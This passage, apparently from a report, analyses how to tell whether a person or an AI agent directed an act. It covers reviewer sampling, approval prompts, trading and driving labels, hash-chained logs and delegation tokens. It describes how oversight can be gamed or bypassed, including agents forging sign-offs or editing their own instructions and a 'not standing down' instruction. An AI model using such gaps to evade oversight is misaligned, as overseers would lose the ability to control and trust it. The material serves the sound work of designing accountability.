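Reviewing a sample of acts takes little effort, but it catches less than people tend to expect. Suppose a reviewer looks at a random 10 per cent of an agent's acts and recognises 70 per cent of the bad ones among them. The chance of catching a given bad act is 0.10 × 0.70, or 7 per cent. The chance of catching at least one of three is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20 per cent. The agent would have to commit ten bad acts before the reviewer was more likely than not to have caught one.

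The 70 per cent may be too high. At the 39 per cent that Dissanayake and colleagues measured for hidden faults, the chance of catching at least one of three falls to about 11 per cent. The calculation also assumes that each bad act gives the reviewer a fresh chance to recognise the problem. If the agent keeps repeating a mistake that the reviewer does not recognise, a larger sample will not help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone, so the sample should include the steps that led to each result.

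Choosing which actions to check by their consequences is usually a better use of effort than choosing at random. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a similar share held elsewhere, a person could check every irreversible action beforehand for less than a tenth of the work of a 10 per cent random sample, and the chance of catching a bad one would rise from 7 to 70 per cent. This depends on the agent or its software identifying those actions correctly, and Anthropic's figure is a model's estimate. Random checks on the remaining actions are still worthwhile because they can reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to list.

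### Was the approval real?

An investigator who finds "approved by" in a record still has to find out whether that person made a decision. A company with a legal duty of human oversight faces the same question.

Time spent is the easiest thing to check, and nobody can read a page of changes in two seconds. In Yan's experiment, the people who approved every act spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A long delay is much weaker evidence than a short one, since the person may have been doing something else. People who fixed the fault also spent a larger share of the time without touching the keyboard, so a lack of typing doesn't show that nobody was paying attention.

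The investigator also needs to know what was on the screen. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products display a raw command on a single line. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much adding information helps. They divided 80 people among four versions of a prompt, and each person judged six harmless and six harmful requests. One harmful request was to send an approved auditor a file that looked routine but contained invoice details the user had said not to share.

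| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds |

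The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the overall decline is large. Approvals of harmless requests fell only from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent. If a person saw only a short description, their approval is weak evidence that they knew what the agent was about to do. A record of the approval should therefore include the prompt as the person saw it.

A person has the power to refuse only if the agent stops when they say no, and if they have the authority, time and enough job security to say it. An employee who has to clear 300 requests an hour, or whose manager overrules every refusal, is mainly there to absorb the blame, a position Madeleine Elish has called a moral crumple zone. Past refusals are good evidence of whether people have this power, especially if the record includes what happened afterwards to the action and the person who refused it.

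The refusal rate is harder to interpret. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. It may also mean that the requests were fine. If 5 per cent of requests are bad and a conscientious reviewer recognises 70 per cent of those, 40 approvals in a row would happen about a quarter of the time, but 200 in a row would happen less than once in a thousand. After 200, either bad requests are much rarer than 5 per cent or the reviewer is not checking. An organisation can find out which by occasionally planting a request that any careful person would refuse and that does nothing if approved, as Anthropic did with its testers. If someone who has never refused a real request refuses the planted ones, the earlier approvals were probably genuine.

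## Rules for labelling an act as human or automated

Investment firms, carmakers and open-source software projects already have to record whether a person or a machine acted. Regulators and programmers wrote most of these rules for simpler systems than language-model agents, but they also had to decide what to record when a person and a machine both took part. EU trading rules require a firm to name whichever was primarily responsible. The US crash-reporting rule counts a driving system as involved if it was on shortly before the crash. The Linux kernel project accepts AI-assisted code only if a person vouches for it.

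### Trading

When an investment firm in the EU buys or sells a financial instrument, it generally has to send its regulator a report with up to 65 fields. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, sets out what goes in each field. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the execution, which includes choosing the trading venue and setting the conditions of the order. The firm identifies a person by a national identifier, such as a passport number, and an algorithm by a code that the firm assigns.

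The firm fills in field 57 only if it was trading for itself or managing a client's money at its own discretion. It always fills in field 59. If a client or someone else outside the firm dictated how to carry out the trade, it enters the default value "NORE" there.

When a person and an algorithm both help execute a trade, the firm must determine which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. The regulation has a similar rule for investment decisions made by several people, but none for those made by a person working with an algorithm. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, partly fills this gap in its guidelines (2016) by telling firms to enter the algorithm's code in field 57 if the algorithm was primarily responsible for the decision. For execution, ESMA leaves the choice to the firm "in accordance with its governance model". Two firms with identical trading desks could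 therefore report the same kind of trade differently while both follow the rules.

The regulation's stated reason for these fields is that the people or algorithms behind a trade may be responsible for market abuse. But the regulator learns less when a firm names an algorithm. If a person made the decision, field 58 records the country of the branch that supervises them, and field 60 does the same for the person responsible for the execution. Neither field applies to an algorithm, so the regulator gets a code and has to ask the firm who was in charge of it.

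The firm also has to give each set of code or trading strategy its own identifying code and use it consistently. That is manageable when programmers release a new version of an algorithm every few months. It would be harder with an agent that can rewrite its own instructions, because each rewrite could arguably create a new strategy that needs a new identifying code.

A trade can also count as algorithmic in law even when field 59 names a person. In a 2026 supervisory briefing, ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm sets any parameter of the order for purposes other than routing or post-trade processing, even if a human intervenes. This test determines whether the rules on algorithmic trading apply to the firm, while field 59 identifies only who or what was mainly responsible for one execution.

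Both fields are likely to remain for some years. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) lists fields that supervisors should stop prioritising, and neither is on the list. ESMA also wants to merge several reporting systems into one, but the new system could not start before the second half of 2031, according to Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*.

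CME Group, which runs four US futures exchanges, requires every electronic order to carry a flag for "manual" or "automated". The technical specification in CME Group's *New Order* allows only 0 or 1 for this flag, so a trader cannot mark an order as mixed.

CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines an order as manual if a person enters it directly, typically with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes to the exchange's matching engine at once. An order is automated if a computer generates it or manages its submission.

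An order can be automated even if a person started it. If a trader types in an order to sell 1,000 contracts, and software splits it into small orders and releases them over the afternoon, the orders that reach the exchange are automated. If a trader enters one order by hand and software responds by entering a related one, the first is manual and the second is automated.

CME's guidance does not directly address a trader who clicks "send" on an order that software composed, which is the closest case to a person approving an AI agent's proposal. The correct flag is probably "automated", because the definition of automated orders covers "any order generated by a computer system", although the click looks like direct entry.

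Each order also carries an operator ID. A manual order must carry the ID of the person who entered it, while a team running an automated system can share one ID, but only for automated orders. The clearing firm that guarantees a trader's access to the exchange is responsible for the accuracy of the flag and the ID, so a second company has a reason to check them.

CME Group has punished traders for using false IDs. Its *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2018) describes a trader who placed small orders under someone else's ID, then entered large orders he did not intend to trade on the opposite side of the market. Once a small order went through, he cancelled the large ones. The exchange fined him $40,000 and suspended his access. Its *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2023) describes another trader who used his sister's ID for a similar scheme that earned him $660.

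These cases do not show what the penalty would be for a wrong label alone, because both traders also placed deceptive orders. They also concern which person was trading, not whether a person was trading at all, so an accurate manual flag would not have exposed either scheme.

### Driving

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways while the driver must remain available to take over. Each car must have a recorder that logs when the system is activated or deactivated, signals the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision. For a deactivation, the recorder also logs the cause, such as the off-switch or the driver's steering. Entries have a date and a time to the second, and the record must show the order of events that share a timestamp.

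The regulation also specifies when a driver's action counts as taking over. Pressing the brake or accelerator deactivates the system only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. The system may weaken or ignore a driver's input that would create an imminent risk of collision, and the recorder logs that too. After signalling the driver to take over, the system normally has to keep driving, and so remains in control, for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car.

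An investigator can usually work out whether the person or the system was driving at a given moment by finding the last activation or deactivation before it, but this does not settle who was to blame. Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, wrote that the recorders that log these changes are meant to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the system and the driver. The UN working party on automated vehicles later agreed that their main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, though the data could still be used to decide liability. This is according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle regulations.

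In the United States, a federal order covers a much wider range of cars, including those with driver assistance that requires constant human attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued this Standing General Order in 2021 and amended it in 2025. Companies must report certain crashes if the driving system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash.

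The order uses a 30-second window because the system's state at the moment of impact can be misleading. In 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. A rule based on the moment of impact would have labelled many of these cars as human-driven, although their drivers had almost no time to act. The window also covers drivers who are still taking over, which took up to about 26 seconds in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study.

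The window will misclassify some crashes. A driver could switch the system off, leave the motorway and run a red light 25 seconds later, and the crash would count as one with the system engaged. Another driver might take over after a long period of inattention, misjudge the traffic and crash 40 seconds later. That crash would not count, although the automation may have contributed to it.

Changing the length of the window only changes which crashes are misclassified. Tesla's safety statistics have used a five-second window, so a crash ten seconds after the driver switched Autopilot off would fall outside it but within NHTSA's.

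A long window makes sense for NHTSA because the order only determines which crashes companies must report, not whether the system was at fault. A report about a crash that the driver caused alone wastes a little of the agency's time, but a court that used the same window to assign blame could hold the wrong party liable.

### Software

Linux kernel developers have long had to add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch. By adding it, they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, which essentially states that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence.

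The Linux kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants forbids agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the patch has to review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line should name the AI tool and the model version. Contributors do not list ordinary tools such as compilers and text editors.

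The kernel's rules use one line to record who answers for the code and another to record what helped write it. Neither line shows how much the person contributed. Someone who wrote nearly all the code and asked a model to check one function would use the same two lines as someone who typed a single request and read the result.

Matplotlib, the project that MJ Rathbun tried to contribute to, requires new code to have a human in the loop who can show that they understand the changes. Under its guidelines, contributors who use generative AI must make sure they can explain why their approach is correct. Maintainers can test this by asking questions during review, which makes the requirement harder to satisfy than a signature requirement. But a contributor could paste the questions into a model and send back its answers, so a written explanation is weaker evidence of understanding than it used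 to be.

Other programmers have tried to record authorship more precisely. Agent Trace, a format that the code-editor company Cursor published in early 2026, can label a range of lines as "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". "Mixed" covers both AI-written code that a person edited and human-written code that an AI edited. This avoids having to choose between human and machine, but AI-written code could get the "mixed" label whether a person corrected one typo or rewrote most of a function. The labels also do not record who decided to put the code into use, which matters more than who wrote it if the code later deletes a customer's data.

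### The purchasing agent under each rule

In the purchasing example, the manager approved 40 orders with one click on Wednesday, and on Thursday night the agent cancelled a contract without asking. The rules that name a primary decider or require a guarantor can apply to these acts fairly directly, but the time window needs adapting. NHTSA's rule depends on whether automation was on shortly before a crash. If an agent runs all week, every purchase would count as automated, including one the manager typed in by hand.

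A more useful rule reverses the test and counts an act as human if a person instructed the agent or approved something within the previous 30 minutes. Suppose the agent places one order every 90 seconds after Wednesday's click, so all 40 take an hour.

| Rule | Wednesday's 40 orders | Thursday's cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Name one primary decider | Decision: manager or agent, depending on the company's criteria. Execution: agent | Agent for both |
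| Use a 30-minute window | First 20 human, last 20 automated | Automated |
| Require a human guarantor | Manager | No guarantor, so the agent should not have been able to cancel |

The rules differ most on the approved orders. The manager decided on all 40 if the company treats whoever gave final approval as the primary decider, but the agent did if that means whoever selected the goods. The time window labels half the orders human and half automated, although the manager approved them all in the same second. A two-day window would give them all the same label, but it would also label Thursday's cancellation a human act, because the manager had clicked "approve" the day before.

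CME's flag would probably mark both the orders and the cancellation as automated, since software generated them all. That would be accurate about their origin, but it wouldn't show that a person had approved the orders and nobody had approved the cancellation. Agent Trace's categories, if applied to purchases, would show this difference, because the orders would be "mixed" and the cancellation "ai".

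Under all three rules in the table, no person chose to cancel the contract, but the consequences differ. Naming the agent as primary decider attributes the company's $30,000 loss to a piece of software. The window rule labels the cancellation without naming a person or a piece of software. Under the guarantor rule, the missing signature is itself a breach, and somebody has to explain why the cancellation went through without one.

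The guarantor rule works only if someone can refuse an unsigned act. Kernel maintainers can reject a patch that lacks a sign-off, but the supplier's website accepted any cancellation that came from the agent's login. To apply the rule, the company would have had to remove the agent's power to cancel contracts or put a check between the agent and the website.

None of the three labels would lead an investigator to Monday's settings, which had no rule on contracts. The company could also require a guarantor for the settings, and the manager would then answer for everything the agent did under them. It would be clear whom to question, but every act would carry the manager's name, so the label would no longer distinguish directed acts from autonomous ones.

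### How people could game the labels

A company that has to name a primary decider can choose criteria that suit it. If it always names whoever drew up the order, it will attribute nearly every purchase to the agent. If it always names the last person who could have stopped the order, it may name a junior employee who had two seconds to review it. Setting the criteria in advance, as EU law requires, prevents a company from changing them after a loss, but a company that expects losses can still choose criteria that protect its senior staff.

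If the rule uses a time window, people can change how an act is labelled by timing their instructions. A manager who wanted to avoid responsibility could tell the agent on Wednesday afternoon to cancel the contract on Thursday night. A 30-minute window would label the cancellation automated, even though the manager directed it. Another manager, wanting to appear diligent, could send "carry on" every 29 minutes, or have a script do it. This is a greater problem for agents than for cars, because anyone can schedule a purchase, but a driver or carmaker can rarely predict a crash 30 seconds ahead.

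Requiring a guarantor encourages people to sign without reading. The signature may not come from a person, because a "Signed-off-by" line is ordinary text and an agent with access to a developer's account can type it. An organisation can also assign the signing to an employee who has no real power to refuse, which puts that person in Elish's moral crumple zone. The rule's one practical advantage over the other two is that even a careless or forged sign-off gives an investigator a named person to question, and that person has a strong reason to say if they never approved the act.

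## Logging agent actions and linking them to a person

An action log is a time-ordered record of what an agent did, what triggered each action and who approved it. It can explain more about why an agent acted than a short label such as "automated". From a good log of the purchasing agent's week, a reader could work out that the manager approved Wednesday's orders, that nobody approved Thursday's cancellation, and that Monday's settings left out contracts.

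Researchers proposed logging agents' actions when agents still failed at many simple tasks. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggested three ways to find out what agents were doing: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of an agent's inputs and outputs. They wanted investigators to be able to trace an agent's behaviour to particular choices by its user, but left open how much detail a log should hold.

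### What a log entry has to contain

The table shows an invented entry for the 17th of the 40 orders that the manager approved on Wednesday.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the log | Entry 655, with a code computed from entry 654 | Has anyone changed or removed an entry? |
| Software | Purchasing agent 3.2, with the name and version of its model | Which agent acted? |
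| Trigger | Timer, Wednesday at 10:00:00. The manager created this weekly job on Monday | Did a person start the session? |
| Standing instructions | Version 4, with a saved copy. The manager made the last edit, on Monday at 09:20 | What were the agent's advance instructions, and who wrote them? |
| Inputs | Wednesday's stock report, and prices from three suppliers' websites | What information did the choice depend on? |
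| Proposed act | Buy 60 boxes of printer paper for $1,440 | What did the agent choose? |
| Approver | The purchasing manager, through a personal login | Who agreed to this act? |
| What the approver saw | Saved copy of the screen: 40 orders, each with a supplier, quantity and price | What could the approver have known? |
| Time on screen | 10:01:52 to 10:02:11 | Was there time to read it? |
| Changes by a person | None | Did anyone edit, refuse or stop the act? |
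| Chain of delegation | Company to manager to agent, through a supplier login that can order and cancel | On whose authority did the agent act? |
| Act as carried out | Order for 60 boxes at $1,440, sent at 10:26:11 | Did the agent do what the approver had agreed to? |
| Result | The supplier accepted the order and sent a confirmation number | What happened? |

The approval makes this a directed act, though a hasty one. The manager had the list open for 19 seconds, less than half a second per order.

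The entry for Thursday's cancellation would also list a timer as the trigger and version 4 of the instructions, but its approver field would contain "not required". An empty field could also mean that the agent asked and received no answer, or that the software failed to save the reply. "Not required" also points the reader to the settings, which lack a rule on contracts.

A log that records only "timer" as an action's trigger could hide an order that a person gave in advance. The trigger field therefore needs to identify who created the scheduled job and what they asked for.

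An agent's standing instructions also need a version history, because some agents can edit their own. A saved copy of each version, with the time and the editor, would have shown whether a person or the agent wrote the line about not standing down in MJ Rathbun's instructions.

Published designs cover most of these fields. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a logging system that stores eight things about each event:

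- the act that the model proposed
- the rules that the software checked
- any human approval, with the approver's identity, the prompt they saw and the time
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the information that the agent used
- the versions of the software
- any delegation from another agent

None of the eight fields records what started the session or who last edited the standing instructions. An organisation that wants to distinguish directed acts from autonomous ones would have to add both, along with a field for how long the approver looked at the approval prompt.

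*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) recommends that override logs record whether the person approved, modified or denied the agent's proposed action. An organisation can then calculate how often its staff overrule the agent, and an investigator can compare one approval with the same person's earlier decisions.

Designers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) includes it in a proposed audit trail so that a reader can see why the agent decided to act. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid storing it. An investigator deciding whether a person directed an act can use the reasoning mainly as a lead. If the agent wrote "the manager wants this contract gone", the investigator should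 look for a message from the manager, but the sentence does not prove that one exists.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for the relevant safety-check records. A text search of ordinary logs returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant record. They chose both the failures and the queries, so the advantage is likely to be smaller in a real investigation.

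### How a hash chain reveals tampering

An operator who fears blame has a reason to alter the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a different one. In practice, nobody can construct a different record with the same hash.

The chain works as follows:

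1. The logging software writes an entry and calculates its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the next entry, then calculates the hash of the new entry, including the copied code.
3. It repeats this for every entry, so each hash depends on everything earlier in the log.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to an outside party, who stores it with the time of arrival.
5. To check the log later, an investigator recalculates all the hashes and compares the result with the outside party's copy.

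Suppose Thursday's cancellation is entry 812 and its hash begins with c07d. The software copies that hash into entry 813. On Friday, after the supplier calls, someone at the company changes entry 812 to name a junior colleague as the approver. The hash of entry 812 now begins with 5be2, which doesn't match the hash copied into entry 813.

The person could also recalculate the hash of entry 812 and every later entry, which takes a computer seconds. The altered log would then be consistent with itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system of this type, acknowledges that only a hash stored elsewhere can expose such a rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the log and stores all the hashes, anyone who relies on the log is still relying on the operator.

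The method is older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents and Schneier and Kelsey's design for protecting logs on computers that an attacker might later take over.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the protection by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten different positions. Ordinary logging detected nothing. A hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. Sealing the entries in batches of 100, with a single hash for each batch, made those changes detectable too.

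The tests also included forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows a different one to each investigator. Each version is internally consistent, so checking one alone doesn't reveal the fork. The system detected all ten forks once it had posted its hashes on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls.

A blockchain is not always necessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues think storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides of a dispute already trust it. They recommend a blockchain when the parties have not agreed on a neutral record-keeper, but they did not test a blockchain against the alternatives.

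The measured costs are low:

| | Ordinary log | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per event | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Lodging hashes for 100,000 events | None | $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself |

The fees are projected from measured network use and assumed prices, with one hash lodged for every 100 events. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of recent entries would lack outside protection at any moment. Lodging a hash every ten events would shorten this to ten seconds and raise the low-cost fee to about $23.

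Storage would cost more if the log included what each approver saw. A 200-kilobyte screenshot takes about 400 times as much space as one of these entries, although the manager's 40 orders could share a single screenshot. None of these figures includes the time people spend reading the log.

### What an intact log can miss

An unbroken chain whose latest hash matches the outside copy proves that nobody has changed the entries since the outside party received that hash, but the entries may have been false when the software wrote them. If the software records "approved by the purchasing manager" when nobody approved anything, the false entry still gets a valid hash.

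*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28. The perfect scores in the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues were for changes made after the software had recorded an event, the only kind of tampering a hash chain can detect.

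Zhao illustrates missing entries with an invented assistant, like one a law firm might use, that summarises documents and emails them to people outside the firm. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log did not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's record proves that the account sent a fourth email, but not whether the agent or a person sent it.

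For a hybrid actor, giving the agent its own login would remove much of this uncertainty. The supplier could then tell from its records which orders the manager typed in and which the agent placed. This works only if the manager does not also use the agent's login, and to be sure of that, the company would need to keep the password from the manager.

The best way to find omissions in the log is to compare it with someone else's records. In the purchasing example, the company could ask each supplier for a list of orders and cancellations. Any that appear only on the supplier's list are missing from the log, and any that appear only in the log may be false.

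Zhao proves that such a comparison is sometimes unavoidable. The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit acts from their log but never invent them, and that outside record-keepers are accurate. Suppose the company claims that a person approves every act. One unapproved cancellation disproves this, provided the record of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim requires evidence that no unapproved act is missing from the log, and the company's own log cannot provide that evidence, even if it is signed.

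Instructions can also reach an agent outside the logged channel. The manager might use an unlogged private chat application, or might leave a note in a folder that the agent reads every night, asking it to cancel the contract. In the second case, the log would show that a timer started the agent, that it read a file and that it cancelled the contract, but it would show no message from a person. A record of who wrote each input, and when, would expose the note, but not a telephone call in which the manager asked a colleague to write it.

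To reduce omissions, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the software through which the agent acts could run on protected hardware that proves to outsiders which program it is running. An operator could then not quietly replace the software with a version that skips some entries. They have not built this, and it would still not capture conversations between people.

### Linking an agent to a person

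Even a complete log is of limited use to outsiders who don't know whose agent it describes. Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's outputs, with a card listing details such as the agent's user, its developer and the tools it can access. A website receiving a request could then see that it came from an agent, and a regulator investigating a scam could ask the company running the agent to shut it down.

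Two later papers from the same group developed this idea. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as one chat session, because thousands of people may use the same model at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) separates the identifier from identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal person or company. In one of its examples, a telephone call placed by an agent is tagged with the identity of whoever controls the agent.

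Organisations usually link an agent's actions to a named employee. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends giving every AI identity a designated human owner, who must be genuinely accountable. An owner who cannot stop the agent, or who has left the company, would be accountable in name only.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Surapani and colleagues consider an action with valid credentials but no traceable human more dangerous than one with no credentials, because the former looks legitimate.

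A signed delegation also states the limits of what the person allowed. Under the proposal in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has permitted the action in question. The proposal extends the technology that already lets someone give a calendar application access to their events without sharing a password.

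In the purchasing example, the manager would sign in to a company server and approve the agent's permission. The server would issue a digitally signed token that named the manager and the agent, allowed orders of up to $5,000 from three suppliers, and expired on Friday at 18:00. Each supplier's website would check the signature, the limits and the expiry time before accepting an order. On Thursday night, the supplier's website would have refused the cancellation because the token did not cover contracts.

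This would have saved the company $30,000, but only if the supplier's website checked such tokens. Companies are building parts of the system for online shopping. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants verify an agent's identity.

It is harder to translate an ordinary request into limits that a computer can check. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent passes the task to a second agent, which finds a fare of $847. A payment service can easily enforce a spending limit of $1,500, but it has no standard way to check that the second agent received its authority from the first, or that this was the cheapest flight. If the user cancels the trip while the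 agents are working, the permission to pay may still be valid until its expiry time.

### Why the owner may not have been steering

A signed permission can prove who authorised an agent without proving who chose a particular act. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two things that a signature might prevent someone from denying: that the holder of a secret key signed something, and that a person understood and intended the specific result. Cryptography can reliably establish who held the key, but no existing signature can establish understanding and intent when a person approves a general goal and a model works out the steps.

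The manager's token would have identified the manager as the person behind everything the agent did until Friday evening, including both an order the manager requested by name and one the agent placed at three in the morning.

A signature on each action is better evidence of a person's approval than a general permission. If the manager had to sign every order with a physical security key, the log would show that someone with the key had approved it. The manager could still have signed without reading, or lent the key to an assistant. If the key were instead a file on the agent's computer, the agent could have signed orders itself.

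An approval recorded by the agent's own software is even weaker. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window, but the company's authorisation server has no record of permission for that email. The email broke the company's rule requiring permission through the server, but the user may still have wanted to send it. An act can therefore be unauthorised but still directed by a person, so an investigator should record the two findings separately.

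*Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues that linking an agent to a legal person is useful even when that person is not fully responsible for what the agent does. That person may have the messages and instruction files that would show who was steering the agent.

### Draft standards

Most standards for agent logs and identities are still drafts. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to assess whether these systems would be effective or practical at scale. The wording of the drafts will matter because a company can comply with a standard without recording any field that the standard leaves out.

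The draft closest to this purpose is the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In mid-August 2026, Surapani and colleagues listed it as a proposal by individuals, but by September an IETF working group had taken it up. AIMS requires tamper-evident records that let a reader reconstruct an agent's behaviour and its authority to act. Under the draft, a confirmation in the agent's own interface does not by itself count as authorisation.

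Zhao points out that the minimum fields AIMS prescribes include the requested action but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. A purchasing log that met only this minimum could record that the agent cancelled a contract without recording which one.

According to Surapani and colleagues, a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. But NIST's July 2026 draft on AI documentation covers only models and datasets, leaving whole systems for later. Zhao notes that the draft therefore has no defined field for a deployed agent's approval rules, such as the manager's settings.

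An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and a European logging standard was awaiting approval in September. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, but Zhao observes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

### Privacy, surveillance and self-hosted agents

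A log detailed enough to show who steered an agent also contains a lot of information about the people around it. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do more of what people used to do themselves, logs of agents' actions will also record much of their users' lives. Surapani and colleagues add that a complete log may hold personal data, intermediate reasoning and details of access permissions, which makes it attractive to thieves.

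One safeguard is to limit who can read which records. Chan and colleagues suggest giving most readers only totals or records without names. An investigator who needs to identify someone would have to show a compelling reason, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor looking into three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. This protection depends on a cooperative process, because anyone who obtains the master key for a batch can read the whole batch.

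The system in *aiAuthZ* can delete the contents of old events without breaking a log that nobody may alter, because it encrypts those contents and stores them separately from the hashes. After the retention period, it erases the contents and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain of hashes remains intact, and it is still possible to prove that each decision was made and what its outcome was.

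It is uncertain whether this satisfies privacy law, and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their own version does. Erasure also weakens accountability, because the company could still prove that the manager approved something at 10:02 on Wednesday but could no longer show what was on the screen. Erasing old contents is reasonable for routine orders, but a company should suspend it for any act under dispute.

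The time an approver spends on each screen is useful evidence after an incident, but employees have reason to object to logging it because their employer could also use it to rank them by speed. Approvers who know that quick decisions look bad can leave the screen open while doing something else, which makes the record less reliable. Using this data only for incident investigations would reduce both problems, though staff would have to trust the company to comply.

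The same fields can protect employees. If a company blames an employee for a bad approval, the employee could use them to show that the prompt omitted the important detail, or that the job left no time to read the prompt. Employees need access to the log to make that defence, so a company that lets only managers read it is monitoring employees without giving them this protection.

Storage is a smaller objection for a single agent, but logs may have to be kept for years because harm can appear late, and large organisations may run thousands of agents. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full records for high-risk acts and summaries for the rest. Someone has to decide in advance which acts are high-risk, and a company that did not think to require approval for cancelling a contract might not think to log the cancellation fully either.

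Self-hosted agents are the hardest case because the person who runs one on their own computer controls the software and the log, and decides whether to send hashes to anyone else. They can switch logging off before an incident or delete the whole log afterwards.

The software may not keep a suitable log. Yu examined ZeroClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents (18,000 GitHub stars). It had no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. References to human approval appeared in 17 of its 200 files, but only one of those files was in the module meant for approvals. Yu studied one fast-growing project in early 2026, so other programs, or later versions of ZeroClaw, may do better.

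Chan and colleagues propose relying on the companies that self-hosted agents still need. A cloud provider could ask customers running very large numbers of agents to prove that they keep logs. Banks and websites could refuse requests from agents without a recognised identifier. An agent can avoid such rules by operating a website as a person would. The rules could also force people to use agents from a few approved companies. To reduce this second problem, Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites, as a possible model for agent identifiers.

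Each of these outside companies would hold only part of the record. GitHub can record what an account posts and when, but not the private messages between an operator and an agent running elsewhere. A model provider may have some of those messages, but MJ Rathbun's operator switched between providers, and some providers offer business customers a service that keeps no logs.

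## Detecting accounts run partly by people and partly by software

Anyone investigating a self-hosted agent from outside usually has no log and must rely on the account's public activity. Researchers have studied social media accounts this way since about 2010, when programs posting news and spam were already common on Twitter. They soon found that people and software often shared an account, and called such accounts cyborgs.

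### Sorting accounts into human, bot and cyborg

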